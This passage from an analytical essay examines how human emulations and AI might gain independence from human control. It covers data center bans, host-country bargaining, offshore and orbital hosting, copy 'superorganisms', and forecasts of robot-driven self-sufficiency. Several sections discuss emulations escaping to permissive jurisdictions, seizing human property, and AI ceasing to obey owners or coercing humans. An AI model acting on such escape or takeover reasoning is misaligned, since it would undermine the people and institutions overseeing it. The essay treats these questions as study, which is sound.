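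New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had already imposed the first statewide moratorium on July 14. It covers data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more, and lasts up to a year. Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center Moratorium* reports that projects wanting nearly 12 gigawatts were then waiting for a grid connection in the state. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, the order pauses the review of incomplete applications only, so developers with complete applications can proceed. The threshold would exempt a 30-megawatt site for one early emulation but cover a site for two. Once an emulation needed only 100 chips, a site below the threshold could run more than 300 emulations.

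All this has stopped very little construction. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports an October count by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm found about 21 gigawatts of planned data centers in areas with local moratoriums, but it expected delays to only 2.3 gigawatts. Developers often already had the affected permit or would not need it until the pause was over. The count excludes a statewide permit freeze in Texas, which may matter more than all the local bans together.

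Texas governor Greg Abbott, who once called the state the "epicenter of AI development", told its environmental regulator on September 21 to stop issuing permits for data center projects while officials checked how much water and power the projects would use. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, call a long freeze there the biggest risk to their forecast of American construction. About three-quarters of the capacity due in the top 20 states in 2027 was already under construction when they wrote, so a freeze would barely affect it. Most of the 62 gigawatts they expect in 2028 had not been started, and Texas accounts for close to 30 percent of that. In October, Oregon froze air and water permits until July 2027.

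Texas did not fully enforce its freeze at first. *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (Foxhall, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Public Citizen found at least six construction permits that the regulator had approved after the governor's order. The agency then suspended them. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that Public Citizen and another group, FracTracker, counted 35 permitting actions of all kinds in the weeks after the order.

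None of these measures shuts down a data center that is already running. Refusing permits therefore gives humans the same kind of bargaining power over emulations as withholding new chips, because it limits growth but leaves the existing population alone. The people who control permits also have no common plan. The Memphis city council split 6–6 on an 18-month pause, then passed a 135-day pause 7–5. A developer refused by one county can usually try another, or move to another state if the whole state closes to new data centers.

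### When the host changes its mind

Texas also shows the danger of choosing a host for its friendliness. Economists know the problem from mining and oil, where a foreign company can demand generous terms before it invests because it can still go elsewhere. Once it has dug a mine, it cannot move it, so the government can raise taxes or rewrite the contract. Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) summarizes the idea as the company's assets turning into hostages.

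A data center is only partly like a mine. The building, the cooling plant and the grid connection have to stay where they are. The servers, which in an AI data center usually cost more than the building, can leave by truck. What keeps them in place is the lack of anywhere to plug them in. Suppose the chips have *L* years of useful life left and moving would leave them idle for *d* years. If the move itself costs nothing and the new host charges no tax, the owner earns more by staying as long as the old host's tax takes a share *t* of operating profit no larger than

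*t* = *d*/*L*.

If the chips have four years of life left and a new site takes 15 months to build, the host can take 31 percent of the profit. If another country has an empty building with power ready, the host can take almost nothing. A permissive state that wants to attract emulations would therefore do better to put up buildings before it changes its laws. The current host could respond by banning chip exports, which would let it tax away nearly all the profit, but it could hardly expect anyone to send replacements when the chips wore out.

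Whether the bargain obsolesces may depend on whether the host can replace what the investor supplies. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. He found that relative bargaining power explained the terms they got, but he did not find the built-in shift of power toward the host that earlier had strong evidence in mining and oil. The usual explanation is that a factory needs a stream of new technology from its parent company, whereas an oil well goes on producing under new management. In one exception, foreign manufacturers in India lost ground over some fifteen years after the government passed restrictive laws.

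Since AI hardware lasts only several years, a data center is probably more like the factories. A host that mistreated its emulations would gain a few years of revenue and then be left with old chips. The need for new chips protects emulations as long as the host buys them from foreign sellers who care how it behaves, but it would give little protection in a country that makes its own.

Emulations are also worse placed than Vernon's companies in one respect. When a government nationalizes a mine, the shareholders lose money but remain free, whereas emulations would be running on the hardware the government seized. They could partly protect themselves by cheaply keeping archives in several countries. An archive abroad guarantees survival in some form, but it does not give the emulation anywhere to run, and the country that holds it may demand terms of its own.

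### Embassies, zones, ships and satellites

Governments have experimented with letting one country's law apply in another's territory. Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep backups of its government data in a Luxembourg data center with the legal protection of an embassy, so local police may not enter without permission. A 2018 Bahraini decree lets data that foreign customers store in Bahrain stay under the law of the customer's own country. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would allow several kinds of data embassy.

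Such an arrangement normally protects a foreign state or its citizens, so an emulation would first need a government willing to claim it. Even if the host's police couldn't enter the premises, the host could still cut the power, as Luxembourg could do to end Estonia's arrangement. The Bahraini decree also gave no physical protection against the drones.

Private zones have a worse record. Honduras passed a law in 2013 allowing investors to run semi-autonomous zones with their own regulations and courts, and the American-backed company Próspera built one on the island of Roatán. A new congress repealed the law in 2022, and the country's supreme court declared the zones unconstitutional in 2024. Próspera took a claim for almost $10.8 billion to international arbitration. Such a claim has a chance because Próspera is a legal person protected by a treaty. Emulations without legal standing would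 have to find a company to bring a claim for them.

The open sea offers only limited freedom from national law. Coastal states have full authority out to 12 nautical miles and control artificial islands and installations out to 200. Beyond that, a ship is under the jurisdiction of the country whose flag it flies. Companies have so far built all their notable data centers at sea close to shore. Microsoft sank a steel cylinder holding 864 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, in 2018 and raised it in 2020. The servers had failed at about an eighth of the rate of a comparable set on land, but Microsoft later dropped the project. In October 2025 Chinese companies announced that they had finished building an undersea data center off Shanghai with a planned capacity of 24 megawatts, somewhat less than one early emulation would use. It depends on power cables from land, as would any such site that didn't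 generate its own power.

Companies have announced far more orbital computing than they have launched. A Chinese group launched 12 computing satellites in May 2025, and the American start-up Starcloud launched a small satellite carrying a single H100 that November. In January 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites. TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on space data centers, the TSMC bottleneck returning in 2027* (2026) is a secondhand summary of an interview with the founder of SemiAnalysis. He thinks that putting one gigawatt of computing in orbit would take 150 launches of SpaceX's Starship rocket, and that reliability and repairs will delay any large deployment until after 2028. At that rate, one early emulation would need four or five launches.

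An emulation in orbit would also need its satellites to fly very close together, for the same reason that an early emulation on the ground needs a single campus. Google has proposed a cluster about a kilometer in radius, under the name Project Suncatcher, and aimed to launch two prototypes by early 2027. But replacing a failed chip in orbit would take another rocket launch, and an emulation of that size might lose several chips a day. Orbit is also subject to law, because under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it.

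Hanson argued that groups who live and trade together rarely revolt, which gives a different reason to keep emulations on land. He warned that banning uploads "into space, the seas, or the attic" might be ill-advised, and the warning also applies if they leave voluntarily. Emulations on their own platforms would have fewer human colleagues and fewer reasons to care what happened to human property.

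### Who would be on each side?

The American disputes over data centers in 2026 suggest that humans would be divided from the start in dealing with emulations. The companies that own data centers want to build more, but many neighbors object. Barkin and colleagues compared the positions of 20 nominees before the midterms. Nine wanted a pause on construction and 11 wanted conditions on it, with each party split about evenly. If emulations rented the data centers, the owners would stand to gain rent, while human lawyers could lose their livelihoods. A rival government might welcome any business that a ban drove out.

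Divisions between countries make it easier for emulations to escape. Emulations don't have to defeat humans as a group if they can offer one country more than it would gain by keeping to a common policy. The divisions also mean that humans in the host country gain bargaining power as humans elsewhere lose it. If every country but one banned emulations, that country's voters and officials would hold almost all the legal power humans had over emulations.

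Emulations would also start out with personal ties to humans, which would create both loyalty and legal disputes between the two groups. Each emulation would remember a childhood and perhaps a spouse. A widow whose husband had become an emulation would strongly oppose switching off his data center. But if the scan destroyed his brain and the law counted that as death, his heirs, perhaps including her, would have inherited his property, and the emulation could recover it only by arguing in court that he had never died.

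Such ties weaken with copying. The first emulation of a man may still be a husband to his widow, but his ten-thousandth copy, working in another country, is unlikely to be. That copy's closest relations are the other 9,999, and Shulman and Hanson disagree about how closely they would stick together.

### Would copies act as one?

Shulman argues that competition would favor what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. An operator could save an emulation when it is sharpest and most rested, make a copy for a task that takes less than an hour, then delete the copy and start a fresh one for the next task. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times. An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape deletion, but a member of a superorganism would accept it. In a market where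 most emulations earn barely enough to rent their hardware, even a modest productivity advantage would let those that accept deletion outbid the rest for computers.

Some people might already be suitable. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies.

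The same procedure would also produce loyalty. Copies begin with the motives of the saved original, whom the operator can test as thoroughly as it likes, and deleting each copy after a short time prevents its values from drifting. Shulman imagines police forces and armies made up of billions of such copies. In his example, either of two powers can destroy the other with a first strike but would lose 90 percent of its own people to retaliation. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary individuals, but for a superorganism that could soon replace its lost members, it would be "no worse than the normal deletion and replacement of everyday affairs".

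If he is right, humans would lose some of their leverage even if they kept all their hardware. A group that deletes nine-tenths of its members every day would hardly fear a threat to switch off that many, provided it could get the machines back later. Its members could also keep a strike going when outsiders offered them money to break it.

Hanson replied on his blog, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, that shared values are hard to maintain and help coordination less than Shulman supposes. In both nature and business, he wrote, values agree closely within one brain or one team, but much less across a species or a nation. As the parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their aims drift apart, and finding and correcting the drift takes a lot of effort. Even creatures with exactly the same values can coordinate badly.

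Hanson also objected to constant resetting. Copies that stay in different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge that learning into one mind. A firm that keeps returning to a single saved worker therefore ends up with someone adequate at every job but worse at each than a specialist. He thought property, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains Shulman described. An emulation can agree before it is copied that the copy's life will end when the copy can no longer pay for its hardware. Emulations would need property law anyway to protect them from other families of copies, so applying it within a family would cost little more.

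Hanson's point about learning is weaker for a guard who watches a door than for a lawyer who has to remember her clients. Shulman's superorganisms look most plausible in the very jobs that matter in a conflict, such as policing and inspection. But Hanson concedes only that groups of emulations might be somewhat larger than today's human organizations, which is far short of a single body that speaks for all emulations.

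For bargaining with humans, the number of families probably matters more than how devoted their members are. In his 1994 paper, Hanson expected a large fraction of all contract lawyers to be copies of one upload, and thought that if scanning stayed expensive, copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job. He also thought some families might centralize their copying decisions to control prices. Such a family would be a monopolist in its trade, and could threaten to stop work even if no member was willing to die for the others. If a thousand scanned people were competing, as in his later estimate, a family that went on strike would mostly lose its customers to rivals.

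### Docile emulations

Caplan doubts there would be much of a contest between humans and ems. In his Econlib review, he argued that employers would choose whom to copy, so they would pick humble workaholics with hardly any life outside work. Humans would be outnumbered but "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge", as shareholders are over employees. In a follow-up post for Econlib the next month, he compared ems to farm animals bred for docility and saw "little reason to fear organized rebellion". He also expected ems to be slaves. An employer could make a few dozen copies, threaten them to find out how much they could do, and punish every later copy that did less.

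Hanson answered that this would make for poor workers. In his response to the review, he wrote that threats of pain seem useful only for routine physical labor, and that the best models for ems are the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates by torture. In *Caplan Debate Status*, also on Overcoming Bias, he added that the first scans would destroy the brain, so either the first people scanned would expect decent treatment as emulations, or somebody would have to kill them against their will. This is a good objection to a society that begins with slavery, but a weaker one to a society that gradually adopts it, since nobody would be obliged to meet a volunteer's expectations after the scan. On the comparison with shareholders, Hanson commented under the review that "controlling isn't always so easy" and pointed to how little control stockholders have over public companies.

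Caplan's optimism is conditional. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on his blog Bet On It, he wrote that humans would stay in charge if the emulations were psychologically like robots, but that human-like ones would "probably do terrible things" to the first humans they met. In his review, he calculated that if each generation of emulations has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance per calendar year is around 40 percent, because emulations live through many generations in a year.

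That figure implies about 100 generations a year. It also treats each generation's risk as independent of the last, although a group that has kept the peace for 50 generations may have good institutions for doing so. The larger problem is the assumed speed. At a thousand times human speed, Caplan's number requires a generation to be roughly ten years of the emulations' experience. If the hardware limits early emulations to about five times human speed, those ten years take two calendar years, and the same 0.5 percent risk per generation comes to only about a quarter of a percent a year. Hanson did not dismiss the danger. When Caplan reported in October 2016 that Hanson saw a 30 percent chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation, Hanson commented on Econlib that he had meant "at most, not at least".

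The owners of docile emulations might move them to a willing host country to escape a tax or a ban on copying, without asking them, even though the emulations would not look for a host themselves. Governments would then be bargaining with human companies that could move their machines, or at least their software. Taxing emulation labor would be difficult in much the same way as taxing any other mobile business, and harder still because the companies' main workforce could cross the border in two days.

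## How fast could emulations stop needing human labor?

Even in the friendliest host country, emulations would need somebody to mine copper, replace pumps and run chip factories. They would stop needing humans for this work once they were self-sufficient. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra 2026) defines AI systems as self-sufficient if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died, starting with the chips, factories, power plants and robots already in place. The same test works for emulations, which would run on similar hardware.

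The test measures only dependence on human labor. It assumes that humans vanish and leave every mine and power station behind, so the emulations do not have to buy or seize anything. In a real dispute, the owners would still be there, backed by courts and police.

### What machines would have to do

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra lists the physical work that AI systems would need robots to do if they were to stop relying on human labor. Just to keep running, they would need robots to maintain, repair and eventually replace their power supply and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build new data centers and power stations. Over many doublings, they would need new sources of energy and materials as the old ones ran short. The robots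 would need mines, factories and repair shops of their own.

Even emulations that did not want to grow would need most of this, because their chips would fail and only a working chip industry could make replacements.

Cotra's test also requires that machines already do the work, not just that they could. If software can run power plants but humans still run them, the power may fail when the humans disappear. She expects only a short delay between machines being able to do the work and doing it, because AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would hold them back by more than a couple of years. Humans could try to prolong the delay by keeping people in control rooms after machines could replace them. This would slow growth, and it would achieve little if other countries automated anyway.

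### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026, Cotra thought AI might become self-sufficient within five years and was more likely than not to do so within ten. In a debate with Cotra later that year, Lee put the chance of this happening within 20 years at under 10 percent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10 or 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world have spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see wheeled sidewalk robots from a company called Starship deliver lunch at four miles an hour. They worked so well that he wrote they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, although Lee thinks the hardware needed no breakthrough. He suspects that repairs, human upkeep and thin profit margins held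 it back. He expects that it will take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion humanoid robots after somebody has one that can do what a person can.

They also disagree about what holds humanoid robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly software. Lee thinks their bodies, especially their hands, are also far from good enough. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it, which is much harder for a robot than dancing. Clara Collier, who moderated, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that nobody has sensors good enough to record what a hand feels, so there is no data to train robots on. She also gave a common reply, that robots could make do with other senses, as self-driving cars supplement their cameras with radar and lidar.

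The answer matters even more for emulations because they would already know how to use hands. If Cotra is right, emulations could put existing robot bodies to useful work almost at once. If Lee is right, the robots' hands would limit how well emulations could use that skill.

Lee's other worry about bodies is repair. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need fixing after a few days, while a human body works for decades and heals its own cuts. Building more robots does not solve this. Let *u* be the hours a robot works between breakdowns and *r* the hours of robot labor needed to fix it, including making the parts. Repairs then take up a fraction

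*r*/*u*

of the fleet's working time. If a robot breaks down after 140 hours, about a week's work, and takes 14 hours to fix, the fleet loses a tenth of its labor. If it takes 140 hours, the robots can do nothing except repair each other, however many there are.

Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate once everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and output was doubling every year. Lee mostly accepted this for manufacturing, where costs fall predictably as output grows, but he thinks reliability is much harder to predict. Ten years ago, software from the self-driving car company Waymo handled 99 percent of cases correctly, and nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent.

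Lee and Cotra's dispute about chip workers' tacit knowledge (know-how that nobody has written down) is partly about whether anyone would pay to automate it. Lee guessed that most routine work in chip factories is already automated, and that the remaining staff are there to fix machines when something goes wrong, often at night. If so, replacing them would save some salaries without making the factory much faster. Cotra replied that TSMC is already the bottleneck, so anything that helped it build more factories would be very profitable. Collier pointed out that a chip also depends on thousands of other products whose makers have less reason to automate. Cotra answered that she expects general-purpose robots to learn many physical jobs at about the same time, as language models learned to code, write essays and answer history questions.

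Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. Cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Cotra said she would expect a longer wait if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years. She also said another route would need few humanoids, with superintelligent AI inventing tiny self-copying machines based partly on biology. Emulations could not take that route at first, since they would begin with human intelligence.

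### Directed human workers

Well before it became self-sufficient, a digital population might need only a small number of humans, possibly without special skills. Cotra describes people wearing cameras on their heads and earpieces through which an AI tells them what to do. Lee agrees that this could work, at least in theory, a decade or more before robots could do everything. An emulated engineer could direct a human in the same way. Humans' leverage would then come from their physical labor and no longer from expertise such as knowing how to run a chip factory.

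Cotra thinks that, alongside millions of robots, only thousands of humans might be needed. Lee thinks it would take many more, because the jobs that are hard to automate are scattered across many places. If a robot can do 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be at that mine to do the rest. He would not say whether the number would be in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. Cotra guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people.

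The economists Jones and Tonetti call such jobs "weak links". In their model of automation, every task is essential, so even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. A simple formula with this property is

*Y* = 1 / (*h*/*H* + (1 − *h*)/*M*),

where *h* is the share of tasks that only humans can do, *H* is how much of that work they do, *M* is how much machines do of everything else, and *Y* is total output. All three quantities start at 1. If humans are needed for 1 percent of tasks and machines become unlimited, output rises a hundredfold and then stops rising. If the humans stop work, it falls to zero. On this model, human labor as a whole could remain indispensable until machines learned the last few tasks.

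However, the people who do the work are a different group from humans as a whole. If emulations needed ten million directed workers, they would have to recruit only about one in 360 of the world's 3.6 billion workers. By paying enough, emulations could probably find these workers in most countries. A general refusal to work would therefore require laws against working for emulations, and governments willing to enforce them even against people who badly wanted the jobs.

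Cotra worries that once the number of humans needed falls to thousands or hundreds, AI systems could rely on a few willing defectors or on people they had coerced. She also thinks AI could take control of the world while still depending on humans for physical work. The same applies to emulations. A slave owner depends on slaves without having to bargain with them, so being needed gives workers leverage only if they are free to stop working.

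### Robots in 2026

*Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain's (2026) review for Epoch AI, describes what robots could do in February 2026 without a human controlling them. Robots already delivered food and inspected remote infrastructure. In warehouses, Amazon's Vulcan robot arm picked items at close to human speed and called a person when it got stuck. Lee expects a similar division of labor to last.

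Robots did worse at anything resembling maintenance. None had tried the reviewers' test of connecting the cables inside a desktop computer, a simpler job than many in a data center. One research system plugged in four types of rigid connector without a failure, but took 27 seconds for each. The Chinese battery maker CATL claimed that humanoids plugged flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99 percent reliability, though the connectors were easy to reach. A robot from Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, could unlock a door with a key at about a fifth of human speed. It succeeded about half the time across a set of similarly difficult tasks.

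Rivière and Denain found that robots typically work three to ten times slower than humans, but they regard poor generalization as the main obstacle. A robot trained on one door or cable has seldom been shown to handle another without more training. This supports Cotra's view that robots mostly lack good brains, and an emulated worker would not share this weakness. Sensors are still a problem, though one robot can turn a key without feeling it, which suggests that good control can partly make up for poor sensing.

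According to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), makers produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output was doubling every six months. Counts of shipments in the first half of 2026 differ widely. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites two research firms that counted 19,100 and 22,000 worldwide, and an industry alliance that claimed over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. *IDC* (Gasgoo, 2026) gives nearly 25,000 worldwide, with China accounting for 78 percent. The highest figure, over 40,000 for China, comes from an industry report cited in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026). Even the lowest of these counts exceeds the number produced in all of 2025. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's 2026 shipments from 28,000 to 50,000, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization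 accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026).

Few of these robots did work that emulations would need. Yang (2026), writing in Chinese for the news site DoNews, reports that more than 60 percent of the 22,000 went to entertainment, research, education and data collection. Manufacturing took 13 percent and logistics 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots. Denain and Rivière call the six-month doubling time "probably anomalous" for this reason, and because it starts from a small number. Output of robot arms, which factories have used for decades, was doubling only every eight years.

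Denain and Rivière also calculated how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became very useful. The part in shortest supply is the precision gearbox that turns a motor's fast spin into a strong push at a joint. A typical humanoid uses six gearboxes of one type, and the world makes about three million of that type a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else buys any. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

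Those figures are for factories run by humans and leave out robots that help to build more robots. At first, humans would have to build the machines that replace them, but it would not take many people. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies would need about 40,000 construction workers and then 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff to make 10 million humanoids a year. Most of these workers would probably be in China, so the Chinese government could do more to delay the replacement of human labor than all the world's electricians could.

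### How quickly machines could copy themselves

Once robots can build robots, the number of human workers no longer limits growth. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes how this might begin. AI first directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold as individual workers become twice as productive, better-run companies triple output, and people who have lost office jobs double the manual workforce. Robots then gradually take over the physical work and start to build more robots on their own.

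Forethought estimates in two ways how long the first doubling would take with today's machinery and abundant AI to control it. One is to compare the value of factories and equipment with what they produce in a year:

doubling time = value of capital / value added per year.

The note says US manufacturing used $5.4 billion of capital to produce $2.6 billion of value in 2022, but both figures should be in trillions. Data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* and CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, put value added at $2.67 trillion and capital at $5.46 trillion. The error doesn't change the ratio of capital to value added, which gives a doubling time of about two years.

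Forethought then adjusts this figure to about a year or less. The ratio excludes human labor, which makes up about half of production costs, and a complex factory often takes over a year to build. But automated factories can run day and night, and very capable AI might make the same equipment two to four times as productive.

The weak point is that most American manufacturing does not make machines. The chemical industry alone, which includes drugmakers, holds 27 percent of the capital in the CEIC figures. A dollar of equipment for making pills or breakfast cereal cannot readily produce a dollar's worth of robots. Robot factories also need mines and power plants, which the manufacturing figures leave out.

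Forethought's other method is to calculate how soon a robot would earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three shifts and was twice as productive as the average worker would do work worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price covers only a small part of the cost of a factory that lasts ten years. Doubling the number of robots quickly means building the new factories at once, and building them in a hurry costs more. Forethought therefore raises its estimate to between one and two years, then cuts it to about one because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is included in the robot's price. Forethought has limited confidence in this estimate. The main text gives "on the order of a year", while the appendix ends with "a few years".

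A more thorough calculation gives a similar answer. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), the physicist Damon Binder argues that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses tables that show what each of 398 American industries buys from the others, how much equipment each one needs and how fast that equipment wears out. From these he calculates the fastest possible growth if the economy reinvested everything it made. This deals with the problem of pills and breakfast cereal, because it counts only what machine-making industries and their suppliers can produce.

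But the economy would first have to shift from making consumer goods to making machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that energy production would take about four years to double after full automation, then about two years to double again. A later part of the series finds that redesigning production methods for robots, using only known techniques, might cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. Binder notes that most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Much of the difference arises because his calculation begins after robots have replaced all human labor.

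Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) starts from solar panels, whose cost has fallen by 20 percent with each doubling of production. At that rate, the price of a robot would halve roughly every three doublings, falling from $100,000 to about $10,000 after ten. Forethought also estimates that costs halve every three doublings in the economy as a whole, and every one to ten in particular industries. If a robot costs half as much to make, the same factories can produce twice as many, so the doubling time also halves. Forethought expects the doubling time to halve after every one to five doublings.

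Forethought uses animal populations as a limit on how fast an economy could grow. In good conditions, a rat population can double in about six weeks, and a fruit fly population in days. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* uses a similar comparison to suggest that a machine economy might copy all its parts every few months. Hanson's estimate that an em economy would double every few weeks is close to the rate for rats. Rats show that physics allows something complicated to grow this fast, but they do not show that a machine economy could reach that rate within a few years.

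### From 100,000 robots to 100 million

Suppose 100,000 robots can do every job that human workers do for emulations, and 100 million are enough to replace those workers. Working 140 hours a week at a tenth to a third of human pace, 100 million robots would do as much work as 35 to 117 million people working 40 hours a week. That range includes much of Cotra's "tens of millions".

The number has to grow a thousandfold, which takes ten doublings. At one year each, that is ten years. If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first three take a year each, the next three take six months each, the next three take three months each, and the last takes six and a half weeks:

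3 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 + 0.125 = 5.4 years.

The table shows how the total changes under other assumptions. The two right-hand columns convert the one-year case into subjective time for a mind that runs faster than a human brain throughout.

| When the doubling time halves | Years, if the first doubling takes one year | Years, if the first doubling takes two years | Subjective years at 5 times human speed | Subjective years at 1,000 times human speed |
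|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 20 | 50 | 10,000 |
| After every five doublings | 7.5 | 15 | 38 | 7,500 |
| After every three doublings | 5.4 | 10.8 | 27 | 5,400 |
| After every doubling | 2 | 4 | 10 | 2,000 |

The faster cases require enormous factories. In the 5.4-year case, the last doubling adds 50 million robots in six and a half weeks, a rate of 400 million a year, which is more than four times the number of motor vehicles the world makes annually. The supply of chip factories, transformers and lithography machines would have to keep up, and these are slow to build even when nobody is withholding them. The ten-year case requires 50 million robots in its final year, at least five times what Denain and Rivière consider plausible for the end of 2030.

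The times in the table also count only from when robots are capable enough. By the end of 2026, makers may have shipped about 100,000 humanoid robots, but very few of them could do a technician's job. Cotra estimates ten years and Lee fifty, mostly because they differ on how long it will take to get from robots that can dance to robots that can repair a turbine. Lee estimates that scaling up would then take 10 to 20 years, which is near the slow end of the table.

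### What emulations bring, and what they wait for

Emulations would start with the ability to work out what is wrong in an unfamiliar pump room, which robot makers have spent decades trying to build into their machines. An emulated plumber might need, say, six months to learn to work with a particular robot hand, but copies made after that would have the skill from the start.

Copying would also help emulations acquire tacit knowledge. They could copy one good engineer a thousand times and apprentice each copy on a different machine in a chip factory, instead of scanning every specialist there. But the copies would need access to the factory and people willing to teach them, and the company and its staff could refuse. Refusing may be one of the few ways skilled workers could protect their leverage for years with a single decision.

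Running faster than a human would help with some of this training. At five times human speed, four years of study takes under ten months, and at a thousand times it takes a day and a half. But faster thinking doesn't shorten the time a wafer spends in a furnace or make a robot arm move faster. To a mind running at a thousand times human speed, the nine months it takes to build a robot factory would feel like 750 years. Sensible emulations would slow down or go into storage while they waited. Their speed would help them design the next factory, but they could not test the design until someone had built it.

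Emulations could also operate bodies remotely, as people already do with many industrial robots. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel through fiber to a robot 10,000 kilometers away and back. An operator at human speed would notice that delay but could work with it. To an emulation running a thousand times faster, the delay would feel like 100 seconds, so fast emulations would have to slow down for manual work.

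Cost would be the greater obstacle at first. Forethought's robot does $240,000 worth of work a year, or about $27 an hour, and the calculation assumes that the AI controlling it costs almost nothing. An emulation that needs 100 chips costs $200 an hour. At that price it could compete with a lawyer but not with a plumber. Even after robot bodies were good enough, a human controlling one remotely for $20 an hour would be cheaper until an emulation could run on ten chips.

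Power would also be a problem. If each of the 100 million robots had a full-time emulated operator running on 100 chips, the operators would draw 15,000 gigawatts, over four times the world's average electricity use today. On Binder's figures, energy production would take about six years to quadruple after full automation.

Emulations could avoid much of this by leaving routine work to ordinary software. If a robot needed its emulated operator for only one hour in a hundred, the operator would add $2 an hour to the robot's cost, and a million operators could look after all 100 million robots. Those operators would need 100 million chips, two and a half times the stock of late 2026. This is Lee's division of labor, with emulations in place of humans. Under it, the last 1 percent of tasks, which might hold up AI for decades, would be much less of a barrier for emulations, provided robot bodies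 can physically do them.

The high cost of emulated operators gives human workers some leverage, but it also limits the wage they can demand. If human electricians went on strike once capable robots existed, emulations could do the work themselves at $200 an hour and would have no reason to pay the strikers more than that. The electricians could bargain for up to ten times their old wage, and that limit would fall each year as chips became cheaper. Before capable robots exist, emulations have no such alternative, and a strike could shut down everything the electricians keep running.

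### If AI automates industry first

The forecasts make it doubtful that emulations will arrive while humans still do most physical work, as assumed so far. If Cotra's ten-year forecast is right, AI will probably be self-sufficient by about 2036, over a decade before even Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation. If Lee's median forecast is right, AI will become self-sufficient around 2076, and the first emulations may depend on human labor for decades. Schons's date is very uncertain, so it isn't safe to assume that either self-sufficient AI or emulation will come first.

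In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes measuring automation in an industry by comparing how much it would lose without its humans and how much it would lose without its AI systems. An industry reaches what she calls adequacy when machines can produce at least some output without any humans, though a strike by human workers would be devastating. At parity, losing the AI systems would do more damage than losing the humans, but a strike would still be painful. At supremacy, output would rise if the humans left, so a strike would be welcome.

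She expects AI research to pass these points first, starting within a couple of years, and to produce systems that can learn physical trades from far less data than today's systems need. Chips, power and mining would follow as fast as companies could build and install robots. If she is right, an emulation that appeared after supremacy would not depend on human labor at all.

Humans could keep control of their assets even if robots replaced human workers. Emulations would still have to rent chips and buy electricity from human owners, and they would also have to hire the robots. The robots' owners, rather than workers, would decide whether to stop work, assuming that the AI running the robots still obeys its owners. If it does not, emulations would have to bargain with the AI and might have little reason to bargain with humans.

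Robot owners would find it easier to act together than workers do. Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, made about three-quarters of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. If such dominant makers kept the ability to disable their robots remotely, they could withdraw the robots' labor with a software update, and the government that regulates them could order them to do so.

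## How quickly have cut-off buyers found substitutes in the past?

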